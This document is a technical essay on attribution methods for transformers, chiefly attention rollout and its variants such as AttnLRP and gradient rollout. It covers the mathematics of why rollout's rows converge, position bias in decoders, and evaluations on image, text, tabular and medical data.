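- AttnLRP gives half to the attention weights and half to the value vectors, then passes the first half back through the softmax to the queries and keys.

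For the relevance $R_{O_{jp}}$ of entry $p$ in token $j$'s output, AttnLRP's rule is

$$R_{A_{ji}}=\sum_p\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}},\qquad R_{V_{ip}}=\sum_j\frac{A_{ji}V_{ip}}{2\,O_{jp}}\,R_{O_{jp}}$$

and its rule for the softmax, with $Z$ for the match scores, is

$$R_{Z_{ji}}=Z_{ji}\Big(R_{A_{ji}}-A_{ji}\sum_{i'}R_{A_{ji'}}\Big)$$

The difference matters for a token like b, which receives much attention but whose value vectors are zero. CP-LRP gives b no relevance in this step. In AttnLRP, $R_A$ for b is also zero, but the softmax rule subtracts b's weight times the total relevance of all the weights. If that total and b's match score are both positive, b's relevance is negative. AttnLRP can therefore capture how b draws attention away from other tokens, which methods based only on value vectors miss.

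### How well does LRP match the removal of words?

In theory, this makes AttnLRP the more complete method. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that helps. The study removed each word of a text in turn by blocking attention to it, and correlated the change in BERT's output with each method's scores. It also measured the gap between removing the lowest-scored words first and removing the highest-scored first.

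| Method | SST: correlation | SST: gap | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Removing one word at a time | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

Both versions of LRP do much better than rollout on every measure. The paper's formula for rollout has no identity matrix, so its rollout results may not come from the standard version.

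CP-LRP has a far higher correlation than AttnLRP on SST, even though it ignores how a word affects the attention weights. You et al. attribute this to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which is a linear approximation around the current match scores. Removing a word can change the weights by more than the approximation covers. When they switched individual layers from AttnLRP to CP-LRP, switching the middle and later layers improved the correlation most.

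The evidence for CP-LRP is weaker than the SST correlation suggests. CP-LRP and AttnLRP have almost equal correlations on IMDB, and AttnLRP has a slightly larger gap on SST. The correlation is also a limited standard. In the last row of the table, ranking the words in IMDB reviews by the effect of removing each one alone gives less than half the gap of either LRP method, probably because the reviews are long and repeat themselves. So scores can agree less with single-word removal and still find the words that matter together.

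### The objection to AttnLRP's rule for products

You et al. also raise a theoretical objection. AttnLRP's equal split violates implementation invariance, the requirement that two networks that always compute the same output should receive the same attributions.

Their example is the product of three inputs, 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. A network can first multiply 2 by 3, or it can first multiply 3 by 4. The relevance of 24 splits in half at each multiplication:

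| Input | Computed as (2 × 3) × 4 | Computed as 2 × (3 × 4) | Effect of setting the input to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 24 |

The scores depend on the grouping, although the output and the effect of removing each input do not. You et al. tested this on two small trained classifiers of handwritten digits with linear attention, which has no softmax and is therefore a product of three matrices, $QK^TV$. The networks had the same weights and computed the same function, differing only in which two matrices they multiplied first. Their AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79 with each other. The scores' correlation with the effect of removing pixels was 0.07 in one network and −0.07 in the other.

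The objection is sound for linear attention but less conclusive for ordinary transformers, where the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping. You et al. claim only that standard attention may have the same problem. A defender of AttnLRP can add that a user explains one particular model, whose order of operations is fixed.

The equal split is still arbitrary despite that defense. Nothing in the model's behavior indicates that half the relevance belongs to the attention weights, or that half of a vector comes through the residual connection in rollout. Satisfying the requirement also isn't enough for faithfulness. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both networks, but the correlation between those scores and the effect of removing pixels was −0.37.

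### Which omission matters most?

The GlobEnc comparison suggests that value vectors matter most on two of its three datasets and that the residual share comes close behind. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* includes a similar comparison, but measures the effect of blanking out words instead of relying on gradients. BERT had to choose the right form of a hidden word, as in "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", where the choice is between "do" and "does". The experiment multiplied each method's matrices across layers and read the row of the hidden word. These are the Spearman correlations with the blank-out scores, before and after training BERT further on the task:

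| Numbers in the matrices | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | −0.10 | −0.07 |
| Vector lengths | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Lengths and residual connection | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| Lengths, residual connection and first normalization | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| GlobEnc (both normalizations) | −0.01 | −0.09 |
| ALTI | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.26 | 0.31 |

The result for attention weights is surprising because the task closely resembles the one on which Abnar and Zuidema found a correlation of 0.71. The type of task therefore can't explain why rollout does so much worse on larger language models. BERT is deeper and was trained on far more varied text. The paper also notes that attention-based scores tend to concentrate on CLS, which this task doesn't use.

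Value vectors help in both comparisons, but the results differ for the residual connection. Including its measured contribution raised the correlation with gradients from 0.44 to 0.73 on SST2 and lowered the correlation with blank-out scores from 0.19 to 0.03. GlobEnc, the best method in its own comparison, is no better than random scores in the blank-out comparison.

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* gives a reason to distrust measured residual shares. A vector that arrives through the residual connection already contains content from other tokens, so a large residual share doesn't mean that the output is mostly the token's own content. This is a good objection to interpreting the share in a single layer, but it is less convincing when the layers' matrices are multiplied together, because the matrices of the earlier layers account for that content.

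Value zeroing leaves the residual connection in place when it zeroes a value vector, so its matrices don't show how much of its old vector each token keeps. In theory, that should make their product less accurate, yet value zeroing has the highest correlation. The two experiments use different tasks, rows and standards of comparison, and any of these differences could explain why their results conflict on the residual share.

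The evidence is therefore strongest for value vectors. Nobody has shown how much the feed-forward network contributes by itself, because value zeroing includes it but also differs from GlobEnc in other ways. The comparisons also don't isolate the effect of the output head or of averaging heads. Better layer matrices improve on rollout, but even with value zeroing, which takes every component of a layer into account, their product has a correlation of only 0.31 with the effect of blanking out words.

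## What happens to rollout's scores as layers are added?

As a model gets deeper, the rows of its rollout matrix tend to become more alike. Each row is the map for one final vector, so in a deep enough model rollout gives CLS nearly the same map as a patch of sky in the corner of the image. Rollout's repeated averaging largely causes this, and it can happen whether or not the model's own vectors become alike.

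### Why the rows become alike

Each matrix $M_l$ is row-stochastic, meaning its entries are never negative and every row adds up to 1. Multiplying the running product by such a matrix on the left replaces each row of the product with a weighted average of all its rows. Averaging can't move the rows further apart, and it usually brings them closer together.

In the three-token example, the first layer's rows for a and b are (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05, 0.9), so their scores for token a differ by 0.85. If the second layer's rows for a and b are the same as the first layer's, their rows in the product are (0.08, 0.83, 0.10) and (0.08, 0.11, 0.82), and the difference is 0.72. Each further layer of this kind multiplies the difference by 0.85, so it is 0.14 after 12 layers.

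The Dobrushin coefficient measures how different the rows of a row-stochastic matrix $P$ are:

$$\kappa(P)=\frac{1}{2}\max_{i,k}\sum_j|P_{ij}-P_{kj}|$$

The largest difference between any two rows is the share of a row's total score that would have to move to other tokens to turn one row into the other. It is 0 if all rows are identical and 1 if two rows have their scores on entirely different tokens. In the example, it falls from 0.85 after one layer to 0.72 after two.

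Biccari, Huang and Zuazua applied this coefficient to rollout in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, from July 2026. They use a classical result about row-stochastic matrices and claim no novelty for the mathematics. Let $v$ be the average of all $n$ rows of the rollout matrix $R$. Then

$$\kappa(R)\;\le\;\max_i\sum_j|R_{ij}-v_j|\;\le\;\frac{2(n-1)}{n}\,\kappa(R)$$

The middle term is the largest total difference between any row and $v$. If the coefficient is small, every row is close to $v$, so $R$ is close to a rank-one matrix, whose rows are all multiples of a single row.

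### Identical rows need not be uniform

When the coefficient is small, all rows are nearly the same, so the map for CLS barely differs from the map for any other position. The input tokens can still get different scores within that shared row. Biccari and colleagues give two extreme cases with a coefficient of exactly 0: one where every row spreads its score evenly over all tokens, and one where every row gives its whole score to the first token. The shared row can also change from one photograph to the next.

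Nor do the rows have to become identical. The coefficient of a product is at most the product of the coefficients, which gives the following bound for $L$ layers:

$$\kappa(R)\le\prod_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(A_l)}{2}$$

Softmax weights are always positive, so each $\kappa(A_l)$, and therefore each factor in the bound, is below 1. But the factors can be so close to 1 that their product never approaches 0. If tokens attend almost entirely to themselves, and more so in each layer, so that $\kappa(A_l)=1-1/l^2$, the bound stays above 0.35 however many layers the model has. The rows are certain to converge if, for instance, every layer's coefficient stays below the same fixed number less than 1.

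For a model with 12 layers, the bound allows very different outcomes:

| Coefficient of every layer's attention | Bound after 12 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0 | 0.0002 |

The effect of one layer is also limited, because half of each $M_l$ is the identity matrix and so the coefficient of $M_l$ can't be much below one half. For the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16, the minimum is 0.497.

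### Uniform attention and the measured coefficients

If every token attends equally to all $n$ tokens, the result is easy to calculate. Each attention matrix is $J/n$, where $J$ is the matrix of all ones, and multiplying $J/n$ by itself gives $J/n$ again. As before, rollout is the average of $2^L$ products, one for each choice of layers to use or skip. Every product that uses at least one layer equals $J/n$, and the one that skips them all equals $I$. So

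$$R=2^{-L}I+(1-2^{-L})\frac{J}{n}$$

Two rows differ only in the small extra amount that each token gives itself, and the coefficient is $2^{-L}$.

Biccari and colleagues measured the coefficient in trained transformers with 3 to 20 layers. The second column below is arithmetic from the formula for uniform attention, which I set beside their measurements only for comparison:

| Layers | Uniform attention (calculated) | Trained models (measured) |
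|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.17 |
| 7 | 0.0078 | 0.012 |
| 11 | 0.00049 | 0.00076 |
| 15 | 0.000031 | 0.000054 |
| 20 | 0.00000095 | 0.0000015 |

The measured values are 1.4 to 1.8 times the calculated ones, and they fall by about half with each added layer. In these models, rollout's rows therefore converge almost as fast as they would if attention were uniform. With 11 layers, moving less than 0.1% of a row's score would turn it into any other row.

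The figure for a single input may be higher, because the study averaged the rollout matrices over its test data before calculating the coefficient. Averaging can cancel differences between rows, which can make the coefficient smaller than the average of the individual coefficients, but never larger.

### Which layers determine the shared row?

The early layers count most. Suppose that in each layer all tokens have the same attention row, $a_l$, which need not be uniform. Working down from the last layer, each multiplication keeps half of the current row and adds half of $a_l$. The final CLS row is

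$$\tfrac12a_1+\tfrac14a_2+\tfrac18a_3+\dots+2^{-L}a_L+2^{-L}e_{\text{CLS}}$$

where $e_{\text{CLS}}$ has 1 for CLS and 0 elsewhere. The first layer supplies half of the score, and the last layer of a 12-layer model supplies 1/4096. Real attention rows differ between tokens, so this is a simplified case. But it may help to explain why, in Abnar and Zuidema's sentence model, the first layer's raw attention matched the blank-out scores almost as well as rollout did. Attention there was close to uniform in the higher layers, which would have added nearly the same amount to every word and left the ranking to the lower layers.

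### Predicting age from 72 variables

The models in the July 2026 study predict a person's age from 72 measurements, such as glucose, albumin and LDL cholesterol. Each measurement is a token. There is no class token, and each model averages all the final vectors before making its prediction. The natural map is therefore $v$, the average of all rows. The study uses this map, which loses nothing when the rows converge.

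The models explained 69% to 70% of the variance in age at every depth, while the coefficient fell by a factor of about 100,000 over the same range of depths. If rollout described the real mixing of the vectors, the 72 final vectors in the deepest models would be almost identical. Comparing the vectors would be an easy way to check this, but the study measures only the rollout matrices.

Training changed the shared row slightly. Biccari and colleagues measured its distance from a uniform row by adding up the absolute differences for all variables. In trained models the distance was about 0.15, which means that a variable's score was on average 15% above or below an equal share. In models with random weights it was 0.018, or about 2%. They didn't measure the Dobrushin coefficient of the random models, so we can't tell from this study whether training makes the rows converge faster or more slowly.

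The paper also compares rollout's ranking with that of GradientExplainer, a tool that uses gradients to approximate Shapley values. On average, the two methods shared between 50% and 78% of their six highest-ranked variables, depending on the model's depth. Two sets of six variables picked at random from the 72 would share about 8% on average. But over all 72 variables, the correlation between the two rankings was close to zero.

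Rollout's rankings were fairly consistent across training runs, with correlations of about 0.65 to 0.80, so random variation between runs probably doesn't explain their low correlation with GradientExplainer's. The agreement at the top is more encouraging, but it depends on the choice of six. The data also come from only one group of patients and three training runs per depth.

Biccari and colleagues prove one link between rollout and Shapley values, though they don't treat rollout as an explanation of predictions. The proof covers a simplified model that is a fixed weighted sum of rollout's outputs plus a bounded error. If the input variables are independent and centered on zero, a variable's score limits how large its average Shapley value can be. When the error is small, a low score can therefore rule out great importance, but a variable with a high score isn't necessarily important. The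 proof also assumes that the rollout matrix is the same for every input, which isn't true of a real transformer.

### Decoders favor the first token

Abnar and Zuidema warned that rollout would favor the first tokens in a decoder. This happens because the first token can attend only to itself, so any score that reaches it stays there. Every later token passes some of its score to earlier tokens in each layer, because softmax weights are never exactly zero.

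Two tokens are enough to show the effect. The second token gives half of its attention to the first and half to itself, so after averaging with the identity matrix its row is (0.25, 0.75). Its score for itself is $0.75^L$ after $L$ layers. After 12 layers that is 0.03, and the first token has the other 0.97. The rows become identical here too, but concentrated on the first token instead of uniform.

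*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (Chowdhury, 2026) derives an exact formula for the scores when attention is equal over any number of tokens and the residual connection has any fixed share. Setting that share to one half gives rollout. After 12 layers, the first token then receives 94% of the last token's score in a three-token text and 85% in a ten-token text. In a longer text, the score takes more layers to concentrate on the first token, but the end point is the same.

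The residual connections also give the last token a small peak. With 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, its score is over 80 times its neighbor's but only about 0.00000006 of the total. A graph with a logarithmic scale would show high scores at both ends of the text, even though nearly all of the total is near the start.

This result doesn't require equal attention. In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove that the first token's share of the score in the product of a decoder's attention matrices approaches 100% as layers are added, provided that the learned matrices stay bounded. Their proof, which leaves out the residual connection, also covers two other attention patterns. If each token attends only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, the score still ends up on the first token, but more slowly when the window is narrower. If all tokens can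 attend to an opening block of text, the score ends up spread across every token in that block.

Part of rollout's bias toward early tokens reflects how decoders behave. They tend to give early tokens unusually high attention weights, and the first tokens can influence the output both directly and through every token after them. But rollout exaggerates the effect.

### A correction for decoders

Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, measured the exaggeration and proposed a correction. They keep the multiplication but replace the fixed half with a share measured in each layer. If $X$ holds the token vectors entering the layer and $U$ the update from attention, the share of attention is

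$$\lambda=\frac{\lVert X+U\rVert+\lVert U\rVert-\lVert X\rVert}{2\lVert X+U\rVert}$$

For example, if $X$ has length 10, $U$ has length 2 and their sum has length 11, then $\lambda$ is 3/22, or about 0.14, whereas rollout would use 0.5.

To test this, they estimated how much each position in a text influences the model's next-word prediction. They measured this mainly with gradients and checked the results by blanking out tokens. In the main experiment, they averaged the results over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens each. Influence was often highest at the two ends of the text and lower in the middle.

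For each of three versions of rollout, the table gives the average distance its scores would have to move along the text to match the measured influence, as a fraction of the text's length.

| Model | No residual connection | Fixed half | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPT-30B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| MPT-7B | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.12 |
| Average of 30 comparisons | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.09 |

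Giving the residual connection a fixed share of half, as rollout does, is hardly better than ignoring it. The ten models in the main experiment have between 28 and 80 layers, which is enough for the score to reach the start of the text in both cases. Using the measured share does better in all 30 comparisons. All three versions use the same attention-based matrices for each model, so the difference comes only from the share.

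But the correction doesn't yet provide a heat map for a particular text, because Herasimchyk and colleagues average over many texts to find the influence of each position rather than each word. For models that use ALiBi, a way of encoding position that penalizes distant tokens, they also remove the content of the text from the attention calculation. A method can therefore get the average influence of the tenth word right and still be wrong about how much the tenth word matters in a given sentence.

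If the share stays constant, the correction also only delays the concentration on the first token. Herasimchyk and colleagues prove, under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues, that the outcome depends on the sum of $\lambda$ over all layers. If the sum grows without limit, as it does for any constant share above zero, the whole score ends up on the first token. If the sum stays finite, later tokens keep some of their score. In the two-token example, a share of 0.1 instead of 0.5 leaves the second token with 54% after 12 layers and 16% after 36. The delay is still useful because real models have a finite number of layers.

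### Does this explain why rollout is so stable on images?

Rollout's maps barely change when someone adds slight noise to the image. Nishankar and colleagues measured this with max-sensitivity, which records how much a map changes across a few slightly altered copies of an image. On ViT-B/16, rollout had the lowest value of the 13 methods:

| Method | Max-sensitivity (lower is more stable) |
|---|---|
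| Rollout | 0.090 |
| RISE | 0.186 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.699 |
| AttnLRP | 0.926 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.939 |
| Saliency | 2.692 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 17.176 |

Stability is desirable in an explanation, but it is weak evidence of quality on its own, because a map that didn't depend on the image at all would be perfectly stable. Nishankar and colleagues note that rollout's stability comes with the drawback of nearly flat maps, and the two most stable methods, rollout and RISE, also have the lowest sparseness.

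Repeated averaging would account for both properties. If ViT-B/16 spreads its attention widely in most layers, the shared row will be nearly uniform, and small changes in the attention weights will hardly affect it. But the benchmark rescales each map to run from 0 to 1, which magnifies whatever differences remain. If those differences were mostly noise, the rescaled maps would be unstable. So the remaining pattern must itself be stable, perhaps because it comes mainly from the first few layers or is similar for every image.

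The evidence for this account comes from models of tabular data, and image models may behave differently. A Vision Transformer with heads that attend mostly to neighboring patches could keep its rows apart for longer. Four measurements on ViT-B/16 would help to settle the matter:

- **The Dobrushin coefficient after each layer, for individual photographs.** A value near 0.0002 after 12 layers would mean that the rows converge about as fast as with uniform attention. A value near 0.5 would count against the account.
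- **The distance between the CLS row and a uniform row.** The coefficient can't distinguish a flat map from one concentrated on a few patches.
- **The correlation between maps of unrelated photographs.** If it is high, the maps are stable partly because they depend little on the image. Some dependence on the image would still be compatible with rollout's above-chance results when researchers remove patches.
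- **The same three values with random weights and with a measured residual share.** Random weights would separate the effect of training from that of the architecture, and a measured share would test whether the fixed half causes the convergence.

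## How much of rollout's weakness comes from ignoring the class?

Rollout never uses the classifier's output head, which turns the final CLS vector into one score per class. It therefore produces the same map for "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both. A recent study of breast MRI suggests that ignoring the class explains much of rollout's disadvantage against gradient methods. But several methods that use the class perform no better than rollout, so the way a method combines attention heads and layers matters too.

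### One map for two labels

In the Vision Transformer, the output head multiplies the CLS vector by a matrix with one row per class. If we swapped the rows for "cat" and "dog", the classifier would label as dogs the images it used to label as cats, and vice versa, but the attention weights and every rollout map would stay the same. Training shapes those weights, so in a photo of a cat and a dog on grass, the map may well highlight the animals, but it can't show which animal supports which label.

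A deletion test penalizes this because it records the probability of one class. Suppose rollout ranks the regions of a photograph in the order cat, dog, grass, sky, and the classifier responds like this (the numbers are invented):

| Regions removed | Probability of "cat" | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| cat | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| dog | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| cat and dog, with or without the rest | 0.05 | 0.05 |

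Rollout gives the same order for both labels, and that order starts with the cat. For "cat", its deletion score is 0.11, as good as that of a map made for that label. For "dog", removing the cat first raises the probability of "dog" to 0.85, because the two classes compete in the softmax, and the score is worse, at 0.29. A map that put the dog first would score 0.09.

Rollout's ranking would be correct if the test measured how much the whole output changes. Removing the cat shifts 50% of the probability between classes, and removing the dog shifts 35%. A map can therefore rank the regions correctly for the output as a whole and still get a poor deletion score for one class.

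Most tests evaluate explanations of the class the model predicts, which limits how much rollout is penalized for ignoring the class. In the example, that class is "cat", where rollout does well. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) tests rollout this way and frames its question as whether the map identifies the pixels the model uses for its own prediction.

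Ignoring the class matters even less when each photograph shows a single object. *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification* (2026) uses this argument to defend rollout on CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs with one labeled object each. The argument is reasonable if the user wants to know which parts of the image the model attends to. But a bird's beak may be evidence for one species and its wing for another, and rollout can't show which part supports which species. The paper also uses a gradient-weighted version of rollout to make maps for the predicted class.

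Starting from a class score doesn't guarantee that the map depends on the class. Chefer and colleagues ran their pixel-removal test on ImageNet twice, first explaining the predicted class and then the correct class. Switching to the correct class changed LRP's results by no more than 0.01 percentage points but improved those of their own method by about one point. In photographs with two objects, LRP also gave similar maps for both classes. Chefer and colleagues therefore call LRP class-agnostic in practice.

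### Weighting attention by the class gradient

Gradient-weighted rollout accounts for the class by multiplying each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to that weight. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) traces the idea to work by Jacob Gildenblat and by Chefer and colleagues in 2020. Versions differ in how they treat negative products, which *ViTOL* (2022), a method for locating objects, sets to zero in each head.

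The best-known version is the relevance rule that Chefer, Gur and Wolf give in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*. For class $c$ with score $y_c$, layer $l$ and $H$ heads, it computes

$$\bar A_l=\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_l^h}\odot A_l^h\right)^{+}$$

The symbol $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, and the plus sign replaces negative products with zero. The rule then starts with $R=I$ and updates it from the first layer to the last:

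$$R\leftarrow R+\bar A_lR$$

The CLS row of the final $R$ holds the scores. The method that Chefer and colleagues tested on ImageNet in their earlier paper differs only in that it multiplies the gradients by LRP relevance scores instead of attention weights.

Here is the calculation for CLS in one layer with two heads. Each cell with two numbers gives head 1, then head 2.

| Patch | Attention weights | Gradients for "cat" | Gradients for "dog" | Score for "cat" | Score for "dog" | Rollout, either label |
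|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.6, 0.3 | 2, 0 | −1, −1 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.225 |
| dog | 0.2, 0.5 | −1, −1 | 0.5, 2 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.175 |

The cat patch's score for "cat" is the average of 0.6 × 2 and 0.3 × 0. The attention weights are the same for both labels, so the difference in their scores comes from the gradients.

To see how the scores accumulate, suppose there is a layer below this one. For the label "cat", the only nonzero entry in that layer's matrix $\bar A_1$ is 0.1, in the cat row and dog column. After the first layer, the cat row of $R$ is 0 for CLS, 1 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The second layer adds 0.6 times that row to the CLS row, so the final scores are 0.60 for cat and 0.06 for dog. The rule has traced a little of the cat position's content back to the dog patch, as rollout would.

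Keeping only the positive part discards evidence against a class. In the one-layer example, the dog patch counts against "cat" in both heads, but it scores 0, the same as a patch with no effect. BiCAM keeps the negative values. In Su and Luo's maps for a photograph of an elephant and a zebra, the map for "tusker" marks the elephant as support and the zebra as counterevidence, and the map for "zebra" does the reverse.

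The rule also changes more than the use of the class. Multiplying out the updates gives

$$R=(I+\bar A_L)\cdots(I+\bar A_1)=I+\sum_l\bar A_l+\text{products of two or more layers}$$

Unlike rollout, this rule doesn't halve the attention and identity matrices, and its rows don't have to add up to 1. Chefer and colleagues note that multiplying by gradients typically makes the accumulated values small. If they are small enough, the products across layers are smaller still, and the map is close to a plain sum over layers. The repeated averaging that makes rollout's rows alike then has little effect. So when this rule beats rollout, its use of the class may not be the only reason.

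A further version uses the gradient of the class's probability instead of its score. By the softmax formula, with $p_k$ for the probability of class $k$,

$$\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial A}=p_c\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A}-\sum_k p_k\frac{\partial y_k}{\partial A}\right)$$

Raising all class scores equally doesn't change the probabilities, and the subtraction cancels any such effect. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* reports more detailed maps with this version. But in an example with sushi and ramen, where one class dominated and many others had probabilities around 0.05, the maps from the two versions looked similar.

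### The breast MRI study

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tried to measure how much of the gradient methods' advantage comes from using the class. They made class-agnostic versions of these methods and compared them with rollout.

The study used 1,022 MRI scans of single breasts, labelled "no lesion", "benign" or "malignant", with 792 for training, 114 for validation and 116 for testing. The classifier processes each slice of a scan with a Vision Transformer pretrained by the DINOv3 method, then combines the slices into one prediction with a second transformer. Its accuracy on the test scans was 0.57. It separated malignant cases from the others better than it separated the remaining two classes.

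Each attention matrix in the first transformer covers only one slice, so Poolpol and colleagues multiplied each slice's rollout map by the second transformer's attention to that slice. The gradient methods didn't need this step because they start from the final prediction.

They tested each map by removing patches in steps of 5%, blocking all attention to the removed patches. They calculated the area under the confidence curve for each scan, averaged the results within each class and then averaged the three class means. They made each gradient method class-agnostic by averaging its maps for all three classes. These versions also use the absolute values of the gradients, whereas the originals set negative values to zero.

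| Method | Deletion, one class (lower is better) | Deletion, class-agnostic | Insertion, one class (higher is better) | Insertion, class-agnostic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | – | 0.512 | – | 0.505 |
| Rollout | – | 0.413 | – | 0.565 |
| Last-layer attention | – | 0.407 | – | 0.562 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.336 | 0.409 | 0.621 | 0.537 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.336 | 0.475 | 0.637 | 0.528 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.412 | 0.403 | 0.525 | 0.539 |
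| HiResCAM | 0.417 | 0.421 | 0.583 | 0.568 |
| GMAR, L1 norm | 0.445 | 0.444 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| GMAR, L2 norm | 0.447 | 0.447 | 0.530 | 0.530 |

Grad-SAM multiplies attention by class gradients but doesn't combine layers the way rollout does. HiResCAM is a variant of Grad-CAM that doesn't average the gradients. *GMAR* (2025) uses gradients to weight the heads in rollout, because some heads matter more than others.

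Rollout is clearly better than random, but in deletion it improves on random by only 56% as much as Grad-CAM and gradient rollout do. The 95% confidence intervals for rollout (0.392 to 0.433) and gradient rollout (0.318 to 0.355) do not overlap.

The gradient methods' advantage over rollout disappears in the class-agnostic comparison. The averaged gradient methods score between 0.403 and 0.475 in deletion, and the best leads rollout by only 0.010, well within the uncertainty. In insertion, rollout beats all of them except HiResCAM, which is ahead by 0.003. Last-layer attention does as well as rollout in both tests, so multiplying attention across layers had no measurable benefit here.

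### Is the class the reason?

Poolpol and colleagues infer that part of the gradient methods' advantage comes from class information rather than from how they compute their maps. Gradient rollout is the best evidence for this because its procedure is closest to rollout's. It leads rollout by 0.077 in deletion, and averaging over the classes removes 0.073 of that lead. Each scan has one label and doesn't show two competing animals, so the class can evidently matter even where the defense that rollout works for single-object images should apply.

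But four of the six class-specific maps in the table don't beat rollout in deletion by any meaningful amount. GMAR barely changes when averaged over classes, probably because the size of a gradient has no sign and one weight per head can't separate two patches that the same head attends to. Grad-SAM's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that class information explains the gap. It weights individual attention weights by class gradients, as gradient rollout does, but combines them differently. Their deletion scores can be arranged like this:

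| How the method combines attention and gradients | Averaged over classes | One class |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-SAM | 0.403 | 0.412 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.409 | 0.336 |

Class information helps only in the second row, and the choice of procedure matters only in the second column, so the improvement in this experiment came from combining class information with the second row's procedure.

Averaging over classes may also make the gradient methods' maps worse, which would make rollout look better by comparison. Suppose a lesion patch adds 3 to the score for "malignant", −1 to "benign" and −2 to "no lesion", while a patch of ordinary tissue adds 2 to all three. Only the lesion patch affects the softmax probabilities, because adding the same amount to every score leaves them unchanged. A class-agnostic map should therefore rank the lesion patch higher, but the averaged map ranks the two equally,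 since the average absolute value is 2 for both.

Grad-CAM's results suggest something like this may have happened. Its averaged version scores 0.475, close to random and worse than rollout. Either nearly all the evidence Grad-CAM finds is specific to one class, or averaging destroys useful information. Poolpol and colleagues don't claim that their averaging is the best way to remove the class. Measuring the change in all three probabilities would allow a comparison while altering the gradient methods less.

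The study also covers only one task and one weak classifier. Poolpol and colleagues reply that an explanation should be faithful to a model whether or not the model is accurate. That is correct, but it doesn't show that the same methods would perform better on a stronger classifier, which might rely on fewer and more specific regions. Rollout's maps also need to be weighted by slice, which adds another difference between the methods.

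Results on ordinary photographs also point to a mixed explanation. In the ImageNet test by Chefer and colleagues, their method's gap between the two orders of removal was 4.1 points larger than rollout's. Replacing the gradients with plain attention weights cut that lead by 2.5 points. Keeping the gradients but using only the last layer cut the original lead by 2.7 points, so combining the layers mattered about as much as the gradients. The version without gradients still used LRP scores that start from the class, but in practice those scores hardly vary between classes.

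Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, using a different measure, which compares the effects of separate groups of pixels. They tested ten methods on three image collections and found that using gradients and combining several layers can both markedly improve attention-based maps.

Rollout can match a gradient method without using the class. *Token-Oriented Semantic Communication with Pretrained Vision Transformers* (2026) uses attention to choose which image patches to send to a server for classification. Ordinary rollout usually gave lower accuracy than last-layer attention. Rollout over a selected range of layers did better than both, and it matched or exceeded gradient-weighted attention over the main range of settings. This task suits a class-agnostic method, because the sender has to keep whatever the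 classifier may need. Still, the improvement over ordinary rollout can only come from the choice of layers.

Ayyar and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with one photograph. Filtering the attention scores without using the class removes much of rollout's background noise, and adding class gradients then focuses the map on the main object.

### The same class information, different results

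Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared Grad-CAM with gradient rollout on four transformers. They label gradient rollout "Rollout" in their results tables, but they didn't test the original, class-agnostic version. Their results therefore show how far two methods can differ when both use the class, but not how much rollout loses by ignoring it.

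They used 520 images of blood cells from eight classes and 117 breast ultrasound images labelled "normal", "benign" or "malignant". Each entry in the table below gives Grad-CAM's score first and gradient rollout's second.

| Model | Blood cells: deletion | Blood cells: insertion | Ultrasound: deletion | Ultrasound: insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 0.60 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.44 | 0.63 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
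| DeiT | 0.38 / 0.52 | 0.60 / 0.45 | 0.61 / 0.63 | 0.67 / 0.62 |
| DINO | 0.27 / 0.36 | 0.75 / 0.45 | 0.51 / 0.60 | 0.72 / 0.62 |
| Swin | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.52 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.69 / 0.50 |

DeiT and DINO are Vision Transformers with different training methods. Grad-CAM beats gradient rollout in ten of Barekatain and Glocker's 16 comparisons, loses in five and ties in one, so their statement that it "consistently" outperforms gradient rollout is too strong. Gradient rollout has the better deletion score on ViT and Swin for both kinds of image.

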